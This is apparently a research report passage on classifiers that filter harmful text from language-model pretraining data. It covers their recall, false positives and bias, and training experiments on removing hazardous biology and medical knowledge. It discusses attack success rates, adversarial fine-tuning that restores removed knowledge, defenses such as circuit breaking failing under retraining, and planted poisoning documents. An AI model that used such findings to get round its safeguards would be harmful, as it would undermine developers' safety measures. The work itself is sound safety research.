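Newer filters learn from documents that a large language model has labeled, and these documents can come from the corpus itself. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl and two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb. They discarded most of the safe pages and used about 250,000 of the rest to train HarmFormer, a model with 149 million parameters that reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page. HarmFormer classifies each page as safe, topical or toxic in each of five categories of harm, so it can in principle keep a history of riots while removing a call to riot.

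On held-out pages, HarmFormer found 81% of those that GPT-4o had labeled toxic, with a precision of 88%. The recall varies a great deal by category:

| Category | Toxic share of Common Crawl | GPT-4o's recall against experts | HarmFormer's recall against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 61% | 44% |
| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.2% | 57% | 57% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 87% | 88% |
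| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 77% | 75% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 83% | 88% |
| All toxic pages | 4.1% | 79% | 81% |

The filter misses more than half of the hateful and violent pages, which the last row alone does not show. Sexual content makes up over half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl and is the easiest kind to recognize.

The errors in the last two columns also compound. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, HarmFormer would find about 64% of the pages that experts call toxic, and 27% of those in the hate and violence category, plus any that GPT-4o missed but HarmFormer caught. The expert figures come from small samples, with only 12 toxic pages on self-inflicted harm. Precision on a whole corpus would be below 88%, because safe pages made up a far smaller share of the test set than they do of the web.

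A test on a separate set of short texts that OpenAI published for evaluating moderation tools gives some idea of HarmFormer's false positive rate. HarmFormer found 84% of the toxic texts with a precision of 64%, which means it flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. The rate would be much lower on a pretraining corpus, because web pages are longer and mostly easier to classify.

### Safety Pretraining: a nearly PU training set

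*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) also used an OpenAI model as the labeler, which scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). The abstract describes a classifier trained on 10,000 labeled examples, while the appendix lists 39,000, made up of 30,000 random documents from FineWeb and 9,000 toxic ones from the forum 4chan and two public datasets.

That mixture has almost the same form as PU data, with harmful text from outside sources and a random sample of the corpus. But the model had also scored the random sample, so the few harmful documents in it didn't enter training as negatives. Maini and colleagues also gave unsafe examples up to 100 times the usual weight in training to raise recall.

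The finished filter takes the higher of two scores, one from this small classifier and one from Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model given the same scoring instructions. It assigned a score of at least 1 to 95% of the held-out documents that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher. At a cutoff of 3, where the scale begins to cover prejudiced remarks about social groups and depictions of moderate violence, recall was 75%. The published percentages imply about 150 documents at that level, so the margin of error is roughly 7 percentage points. Llama Guard, an existing safety classifier, caught 26% of the same documents, and a profanity checker caught 9%.

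Maini and colleagues report no precision for these cutoffs, but they say the combined filter scores too many safe documents above 0, which they accept to improve recall.

### What filtering contributed to the safer model

The published summary of Maini and colleagues' work reports that attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. It would be easy to credit the filter with this, but filtering was only the first of several steps. In the experiment that separates them, each model had 1.7 billion parameters and went through safety training and then further training on math problems, which tends to weaken safeguards:

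| Training data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of documents with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on documents with scores of 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus educational texts about why such content is harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus tags on unsafe text, used to steer the model's output | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse, and the whole improvement came from text and tags that Maini and colleagues added. They think a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The experiment measured whether the model would comply with harmful requests, not how much dangerous knowledge it had, so it provides little evidence about filters for weapons information, such as those in *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's work.

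The filter in the second row was also drastic, since a document can score 1 for mild profanity. But the average score on general benchmarks fell only from 42.8% to 42.7%.

The classifier still mattered because it chose which documents to rewrite. False positives do less damage when documents are rewritten rather than deleted. If the classifier mistakes a medical page for a harmful one, rewriting the page should keep most of its information, whereas deleting it would lose all of it.

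### Whose names the filters remove

False positives affect some groups of people more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on five samples from Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They found people's names in the text, matched them to a database with each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

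| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene words (the list used for C4) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate speech terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity checker | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality, based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
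| Quality, based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Under each of the five harm filters, a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically reduce women's representation in training data. The overall effect is small, however. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the harshest of the five. The quality filters removed more mentions of men, and the Reddit-based one raised women's share to about 25%.

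The filters affected some people more than the averages suggest. Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation, though it was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Developers presumably want some of those deletions. "Model" was also among the most frequently removed occupations for post-colonial women, which is harder to justify. The method counts only people with an entry in the database, so it can't measure how the filters affect text that discusses a minority without naming anyone, or text in a minority dialect.

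The classifiers also differ in what they flag as harmful. Of the 2,649 sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, the profanity checker flagged only 36%. In PU learning, the labeled set replaces the word list or the comment collection. If a developer's hate speech examples mostly concern one group, the classifier will learn that mentions of that group indicate harm. Using the corpus as the unlabeled pool helps only to the extent that harmless pages also mention the group.

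### Why not label a random sample?

HarmFormer and *Safety Pretraining* suggest an objection to PU learning, which assumes that labeled negatives are hard to get. A language model can now label a random sample of the corpus, and if 1% of documents are harmful, about 99% of the sample will be negatives in their natural proportions.

Suppose the developer in the running example uses a model to label 100,000 random documents. The sample contains about 1,000 harmful documents, 600 of them hate speech and 400 fraud instructions. If the model flags 90% of harmful documents and 1% of harmless ones, it flags 900 harmful and 990 harmless documents. People then read all 1,890 flagged documents.

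The table compares this with PU learning from 1,000 labels collected elsewhere, of which 900 are hate speech and 100 are fraud instructions:

| | PU learning | Labeled random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 900 hate speech, 100 fraud | 540 hate speech, 360 fraud |
| Harmful share of the "negatives" | 1% | 0.1% |
| Estimate of α | 0.67% | 0.9%, or 1% after correcting for missed documents |
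| Confirmed harmless documents that resemble harm | None | 990 |

Cleaner negatives, the focus of the objection, are the smallest of these advantages because a pool that is already 99% harmless needs little correction. The positives matter more because they come from the corpus itself in nearly the right proportions and can include kinds of harm that the developer hadn't thought to collect. The 990 false alarms are also useful as negatives.

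The sample can also be used to estimate α without assuming irreducibility, with a relative sampling error of about 7%. As in an audit, correcting for missed documents requires knowing the model's catch rate.

### Training on unchecked labels

Without the human check, the comparison is closer. The flagged documents are then only 48% harmful, and the unflagged ones 0.1%. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes a method for this situation called unlabeled-unlabeled (UU) learning, which trains on two collections with different shares of positives. If those shares are θ₁ and θ₂ and the collections have distributions q₁ and q₂, the harmful distribution is

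p₊ = [(1 − θ₂)q₁ − (1 − θ₁)q₂] / (θ₁ − θ₂).

In ordinary supervised learning, θ₁ is 100% and θ₂ is 0%. In PU learning, θ₁ is also 100% and θ₂ is α, so at α = 1% it is very close to supervised learning. With the unchecked labels, θ₁ is 48%, which is much further from supervised learning.

The formula can correct for this only if the wrongly flagged documents are a random sample of harmless text, which they usually aren't. If most of them are news reports about violence, subtracting a share of ordinary harmless text removes recipes and football reports that were never in the flagged collection. The news reports remain, and the classifier learns that they are harmful. A thousand expert-chosen examples could easily be better than 1,890 unchecked flags.

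### When PU learning is still worth using

Language models can be unreliable at identifying harmful text. GPT-4o detected 79% of the toxic pages in an expert-labeled set when given instructions that Mendu and colleagues had written for it. With the same instructions, the share was 55% for Gemini 2 Flash, 23% for Gemma 2 27B and 3% for a smaller version of DeepSeek's R1. Maini and colleagues found that Llama models instead overrated harm, often giving scores of 4 or 5 to documents that people scored 0. One model gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses because of "self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

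These models are well behind current ones, so the figures are a poor guide to how well a labeler would do today. The figures do show that a developer has to test each combination of model and instructions against expert labels. PU learning also requires judgment, because someone still has to decide which examples are harmful.

Secrecy is a reason to prefer PU learning mainly when the labeling instructions would themselves reveal something dangerous, or when the law restricts who may handle the material at all. In other cases, most of the documents that need labels are public web pages. A developer may be unable to send examples of weapons research or illegal material to an outside company, and a hosted model may refuse to process them, but the developer can run an open model on its own computers.

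The cost of labeling matters only when developers label an entire corpus. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, labeling a sample of 100,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each would cost $100, while labeling a corpus the size of Dolma would cost about $3 million. Developers can avoid the larger cost by labeling only a sample and training a small classifier on it, as Mendu and colleagues did. Small classifiers differ in speed; on Jansen and colleagues' equipment, fastText took 42 seconds to process a gigabyte of text and DistilBERT took six and a half hours.

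The advantage of PU learning is clearest when the harmful content is very rare. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* acknowledges that its broad definition of safety probably isn't enough for biological weapons and cybersecurity, which would need additional work. Suppose the example corpus also contains 100 sets of instructions for making toxins. A random sample of 100,000 documents would include one on average, with a 37% chance of including none. Finding all 100 would require running a model on the entire corpus, and a 1% false-positive rate would produce 100,000 false alarms. However, experts can often collect hundreds of examples from other sources, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology.

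The two approaches also work well together. The developer can train a PU classifier on the experts' examples, use it to rank the corpus, and have a language model read only the top 10,000 documents. If those include 80 of the 100 sets of instructions, a model with the same error rates would flag 72 of them, along with about 99 harmless documents. There would probably be more false alarms in practice, because harmless documents near the top of the ranking resemble the harmful ones, but people could still read all the flagged documents in a few days. The 20 sets of instructions outside the top 10,000 would stay in the corpus.

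## Training experiments: what filtering errors do to a model

A filter's mistakes matter only if they change the model trained on the remaining text. Several groups have tested whether they do by training one model on a filtered corpus and another on the original. None of their filters is known to use a PU method with a correction for α. The classifiers learned from labeled examples of both harmful and harmless text, or followed written instructions. The experiments therefore show how a filter's errors affect a model, but not how many errors a PU filter would make.

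### A high test score and a modest effect

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues described Anthropic's attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They tried six kinds of classifier and scored most of them on the synthetic documents described earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given a written definition of harmful content, had the best F1 score, 0.96, followed by a much smaller model trained on labeled examples, with 0.94. Running the large model on the entire corpus would have cost too much, so they used the smaller one.

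One of the lower-scoring methods comes close to PU learning. It compares the probabilities that two language models, one specialized in harmful text and one ordinary, assign to a document. The ratio of these probabilities is roughly the density ratio, and computing it requires no labeled negatives. Chen and colleagues did not try this method on the real corpus.

The researchers then trained pairs of models, one on filtered text and the other on the same amount of unfiltered text. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered model 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the margin above chance. If a model guesses among the four options whenever it can't answer a question, the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered model about 8%. Scores on general knowledge,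 code and prose did not drop significantly.

When the large model was added as a second stage, hazardous performance rose slightly above that of the unfiltered model. Besides the mismatch between synthetic and real documents, Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened because harm is hard to define in a prompt, whereas a model trained on labeled examples can learn distinctions that the instructions leave out. The rise was small enough that chance may also have played a part.

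They read samples of the documents that the small classifier had flagged and found that it had flagged them correctly. They don't describe checking the documents it kept. The model's remaining hazardous knowledge could have come from hazardous documents the classifier missed or from legitimate science, and the experiment can't distinguish between these sources.

### Keywords, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues used a first stage that needed less computation. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of their biology papers on dual-use topics, then kept 6,178 terms that were much less common in general biology. Documents with at least two of these terms went to a classifier trained on about 67,500 relevant documents (positives) and 130,700 others (negatives). The negatives included general biology papers, which closely resemble the positives. Building and running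 the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed for model training.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained in two phases, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific writing. In some versions, the keywords alone decided what to remove. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Filter in phase 1 | Filter in phase 2 | Hazardous, multiple choice | Hazardous, options hidden | General average |
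|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Random guessing scores 25% on both hazardous tests. In the version with hidden options, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so it can't compare the options for clues. Every filtered model scored close to chance on this version. The higher multiple-choice scores may partly reflect such clues, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, but some clues may remain.

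The keywords removed 8.4% of the documents in the first phase. If 1% of those documents contained the targeted knowledge, precision could be at most 12%. Even so, general knowledge barely suffered. (The increase to 57.9% isn't evidence that filtering helps, because nearly all of it comes from one test of predicting a passage's last word.)

The keyword list had a recall of 98% in tests, but this is weak evidence of its recall on web pages. The only web pages in the test set were ones the keywords had already flagged, so the test could not count relevant pages that the keywords missed. The benchmark questions about hazardous knowledge have a similar limitation, because they are based partly on papers in the same collection that supplied the keywords. A subclass absent from that collection could be missing from both the filter and the benchmark, and the model would then appear safe even if it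 had learned that material well.

### Relearning and looking things up

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the hazardous knowledge by training the finished models on the dual-use papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterward. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text restored no hazardous knowledge to the filtered models, but it quickly disabled "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

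O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, because anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data. The hazardous-knowledge benchmarks and accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering doesn't help when someone supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but every combination of defenses failed when further training was combined with supplied text. A filter with perfect recall would have the same weakness, since a model that reads well can use a document that wasn't in its training data.

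### Removing words instead of documents

Hazardous knowledge can be measured only in fairly large models, so comparing many filters takes a lot of compute. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

They mainly compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. If a history of a city contains one paragraph on a cholera epidemic, a document filter has to keep or delete the entire page, while a token filter can remove just the medical words. One version of token filtering lets the model read those words without learning to predict them, and the other replaces them with a placeholder.

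Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters after removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens, using either token filtering or document filtering. They measured knowledge by loss, the average error in predicting the next token. At any given level of medical knowledge, token filtering left the model better at biology than document filtering did, and the gap grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's medical loss with 1/7,000 of the computation, and the document-filtered model's with about 1/30. Loss somewhat favors token filtering, since the filter acts directly on the tokens being scored, but results on exam questions were similar. Both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and the token-filtered models scored lower than the document-filtered ones on one of these sets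 and on a third medical test.

Document filtering was less effective against relearning. To match the unfiltered model's medical loss, the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much medical text as a model that had gone through unlearning, while the model with placeholders needed 13 times as much.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make relearning harder by using the deleted documents as well. They removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens. During training on the rest, after every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the most clearly medical documents. The table shows how much medical text a model with about a billion parameters then needed to match the unfiltered model's loss:

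| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression raised the amount of text needed to undo the filtering from 100,000 tokens to 2 million, with little effect on general text. But 2 million tokens is still only about twenty novels' worth. A difference in measures helps explain why both figures are so far below the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' test. Loss on medical articles falls as soon as a model picks up their style and vocabulary, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, which require particular facts. Those facts probably matter more for misuse than style and vocabulary do.

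A false positive also does more harm in suppression than in filtering, because filtering only withholds the document, while suppression trains the model to do badly on similar text. Glarou and Jaggi limit this harm by suppressing only the highest-scoring documents. A subclass that the classifier doesn't recognize would escape both filtering and suppression.

### Random errors and missing subclasses

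Rathi and Radford also damaged their filter on purpose. They took the labels from their best token classifier and reversed each one with a fixed probability, so that some medical tokens stayed in and some harmless ones disappeared. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. If r is the share of labels reversed, the total error rate is

1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r,

so reversing 5% raises it to about 15%. Small increases made filtering much less effective, while adding more errors to an already poor filter made little further difference.

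This fits the idea that a model learns more from the first few documents on a subject than from later ones. It also means that random errors are a poor model of a PU filter's errors. Random reversals leave a small amount of text on every medical subject in the corpus, whereas a PU filter's errors concentrate in subclasses with few or no labels.

For example, suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents on each of ten dangerous topics, and knowledge of a topic grows with the logarithm of the number of documents read. Two filters each miss 1,000 of the 10,000 documents:

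| Missed documents | Knowledge kept, average of ten topics | Knowledge kept, worst topic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 on every topic | 67% | 67% |
| All 1,000 on one topic | 10% | 100% |

On a test that covers all ten topics, the filter that missed an entire topic looks far better, but it is more dangerous if that topic is enough to cause serious harm. Experiments with random errors may therefore overstate the average damage from a PU filter's mistakes and understate the worst case. None of these training experiments left a whole subclass out of the classifier's examples and then tested the resulting model on that subclass separately. That would be the most informative experiment for anyone planning to use PU learning.

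At the same recall, a larger corpus leaves more harmful documents behind. A filter with 90% recall misses 10,000 in the example corpus but a million in one 100 times larger. Shilov and colleagues cite research showing that the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stays about the same as models grow. If ordinary missed documents behaved this way, the larger corpus would require 99.9% recall to be as safe as the smaller one. The filtering experiments so far suggest otherwise. Rathi and Radford's imperfect filter became more effective with scale, although they warn that much more capable models may learn from the few examples that get through. Planted documents also differ from ordinary missed ones because they are designed to influence the model.

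### The cost of removing too much

A developer can reduce the amount of harmful text a filter misses by lowering the threshold and accepting more false positives. When Rathi and Radford did this, sufficiently large models came closer to performing poorly on medicine and well on everything else. A low threshold removes nearly all of the medical text but only part of the rest, and a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. But the models got somewhat worse in all areas, and no practical threshold would catch an unlabeled subclass that the classifier scores as low as recipes.

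*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an even blunter filter, keyword rules for removing text about AI systems. The rules flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with other documents from the same corpus. The resulting models scored comparably on general benchmarks, but the researchers still consider such rules unsuitable for production models.

These results suggest that false positives do little harm to a model on average, provided the developer can replace the removed text. Chen et al. and O'Brien et al. also kept the amount of training text constant. False positives would do more harm if the developer had already run out of good text.

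Average scores also don't show which subjects are affected. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, token filtering slightly reduced biology scores but had no effect on other sciences. Because false positives cluster in journalism and medical writing, scores on a general benchmark might hardly change, while a journalist or doctor using the model could quickly notice the loss.

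### Weak labels

The classifier's training labels can also be poor. Rathi and Radford got their token labels from the internal features of another language model, a method that might not work for more obscure subjects. They therefore tried a cruder method, giving every token the label of the document or sentence that contained it. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse, and so were the filters built from them.

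In a harder test, a small classifier labeled the training examples for a much larger one. The larger token classifier outperformed its teacher, but the larger document classifier did consistently worse than its teacher, despite having 224 million parameters to the teacher's 13 million.

Rathi and Radford do not establish why the two differ. One plausible reason is that each document contains hundreds of tokens, so a token classifier is trained on the same word in many contexts and mistaken labels can average out. A document classifier has far fewer labels to learn from and can more easily reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Most of the filters in this report work on whole documents, so training a bigger classifier on weak labels may not correct the errors in those labels.

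The teacher's mistakes were systematic, which makes this test more realistic than one that reverses labels at random. However, the teacher was still trained on examples of both classes, and its training data was not missing an entire branch of medicine.

### Training that tolerates missed documents

Some harmful documents will stay in the corpus, so another approach is to control where the model stores what it learns from them. In ordinary training, every document can change all of a network's weights. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) instead reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Training on documents labeled as unwanted mainly changes that part, which the developer deletes afterward.

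Unlabeled harmful documents can still adjust the whole network, so it isn't obvious why this would work better than filtering. Cloud and colleagues propose an effect they call absorption:

1. The reserved part learns the subject from labeled documents.
2. It then helps the network predict unlabeled documents on the same subject.
3. Those predictions leave less error to correct, so the rest of the network learns less about the subject.

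One experiment used children's stories and a small model that was not supposed to learn about forests and trees. When every forest story was labeled, filtering was the method most robust to retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of that knowledge than filtering did, but it made the model worse at other stories.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a less disruptive version called Selective Gradient Masking. Documents labeled harmful pass through the entire network but adjust only the reserved weights. Documents judged harmless with confidence train the network with those weights set to zero, so that it works without them. Uncertain documents adjust all the weights as usual.

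Their first experiment tried to remove Spanish from a model that read stories in English and Spanish. They left some Spanish stories unlabeled and measured leakage, which they define as

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabeled Spanish tokens).

Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a missed document has its full effect on the model. When 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabeled, a model trained with the new method learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. For the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled. Smaller models leaked more. If 2% leakage carried over to the example corpus, the 10,000 missed documents would do as much harm as 200 would under filtering.

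This result probably wouldn't carry over as well to other data, because Spanish is easy to tell from English and the unlabeled stories were a random sample of the Spanish ones, which is the SCAR assumption again. In a second experiment, with naturally occurring errors, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, where articles on medicine or the environment also contain some biology. At any given level of general knowledge, their method removed more biology than deleting the biology articles did, and more than a strict filter that also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens after either their method or strict filtering, but only 13 million after unlearning. Their method needed 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general knowledge.

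In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each restricted subject its own removable module. They tested missing labels with 800-million-parameter models and texts on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With half of the training data unlabeled, their model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. That is a clear advantage, but a model with 60% of the usual training on virology still knows a lot of virology. In tests with complete labels, the method's results were close to those of filtering up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues note that nobody has yet confirmed that absorption explains the advantage when labels are missing.

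Whether absorption helps with an unlabeled subclass depends on how much it shares with the labeled ones. Cloud and colleagues found some encouraging evidence. When they applied routing to only the word "California", the same part of the network also came to represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". In a larger model, they routed only 20 words related to virology. After they deleted the reserved part and briefly retrained the model, its loss was 0.18 higher on dual-use biology papers and 0.03 higher on general text. The increase on the papers was almost as large when they excluded the 20 words from the calculation.

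However, these unlabeled words are closely related to the labeled ones. The reserved part can absorb fraud instructions only if what it learned from hate speech helps to predict them, which seems unlikely. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies a problem closer to this one, because its monitors have systematic blind spots instead of random label errors. But it studies model behavior during reinforcement learning, so its results may not transfer to gaps in a document filter.

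### Toxicity and specialist knowledge

Missed documents may do less damage when the target is toxicity. *Safety Pretraining* showed that filtering alone can leave a model slightly more likely to carry out harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project and found that the filtered versions were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes. Models trained on data from their own biology filter resisted such retraining much better.

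O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that the difference arises because filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. A propensity is a tendency, such as being abusive or going along with a harmful request. It requires no precise information, so a model can put it together from ordinary language. Knowledge of how to modify a virus comes from a small number of documents, and a model that never reads them can't easily work it out. The hypothesis fits the available results, but the studies also differ in model size, filters and tests.

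Removing toxic text from training data can also make a model worse at recognizing toxicity. Rathi and Radford cite two studies that found this effect. Refusing abusive requests and moderating a forum both require that ability.

Rathi and Radford got a different result with medicine. They trained filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to detect words it has rarely learned from. That wouldn't work for an insult, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences. The filtered models could recognize medicine as a subject but had trouble telling neurology from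 infectious disease.

Missing a few thousand toxic documents may be tolerable and could even be useful, but a few missed documents about a rare and dangerous technique could contain most of what there is to learn about it.

Some toxic behavior doesn't depend on missed examples. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that unsafe training images increase the unsafe output of image generators, but that the models still produce unsafe images when the filter can find none in their training data. The rate of unsafe output in that case was 9.6% with a text encoder designed for safety and 23.1% in a test with real training images instead of synthetic ones. Unsafe output persisted when the researchers changed the filter, which suggests that missed images were not the main cause. Later fine-tuning also reduced the benefit of filtering.
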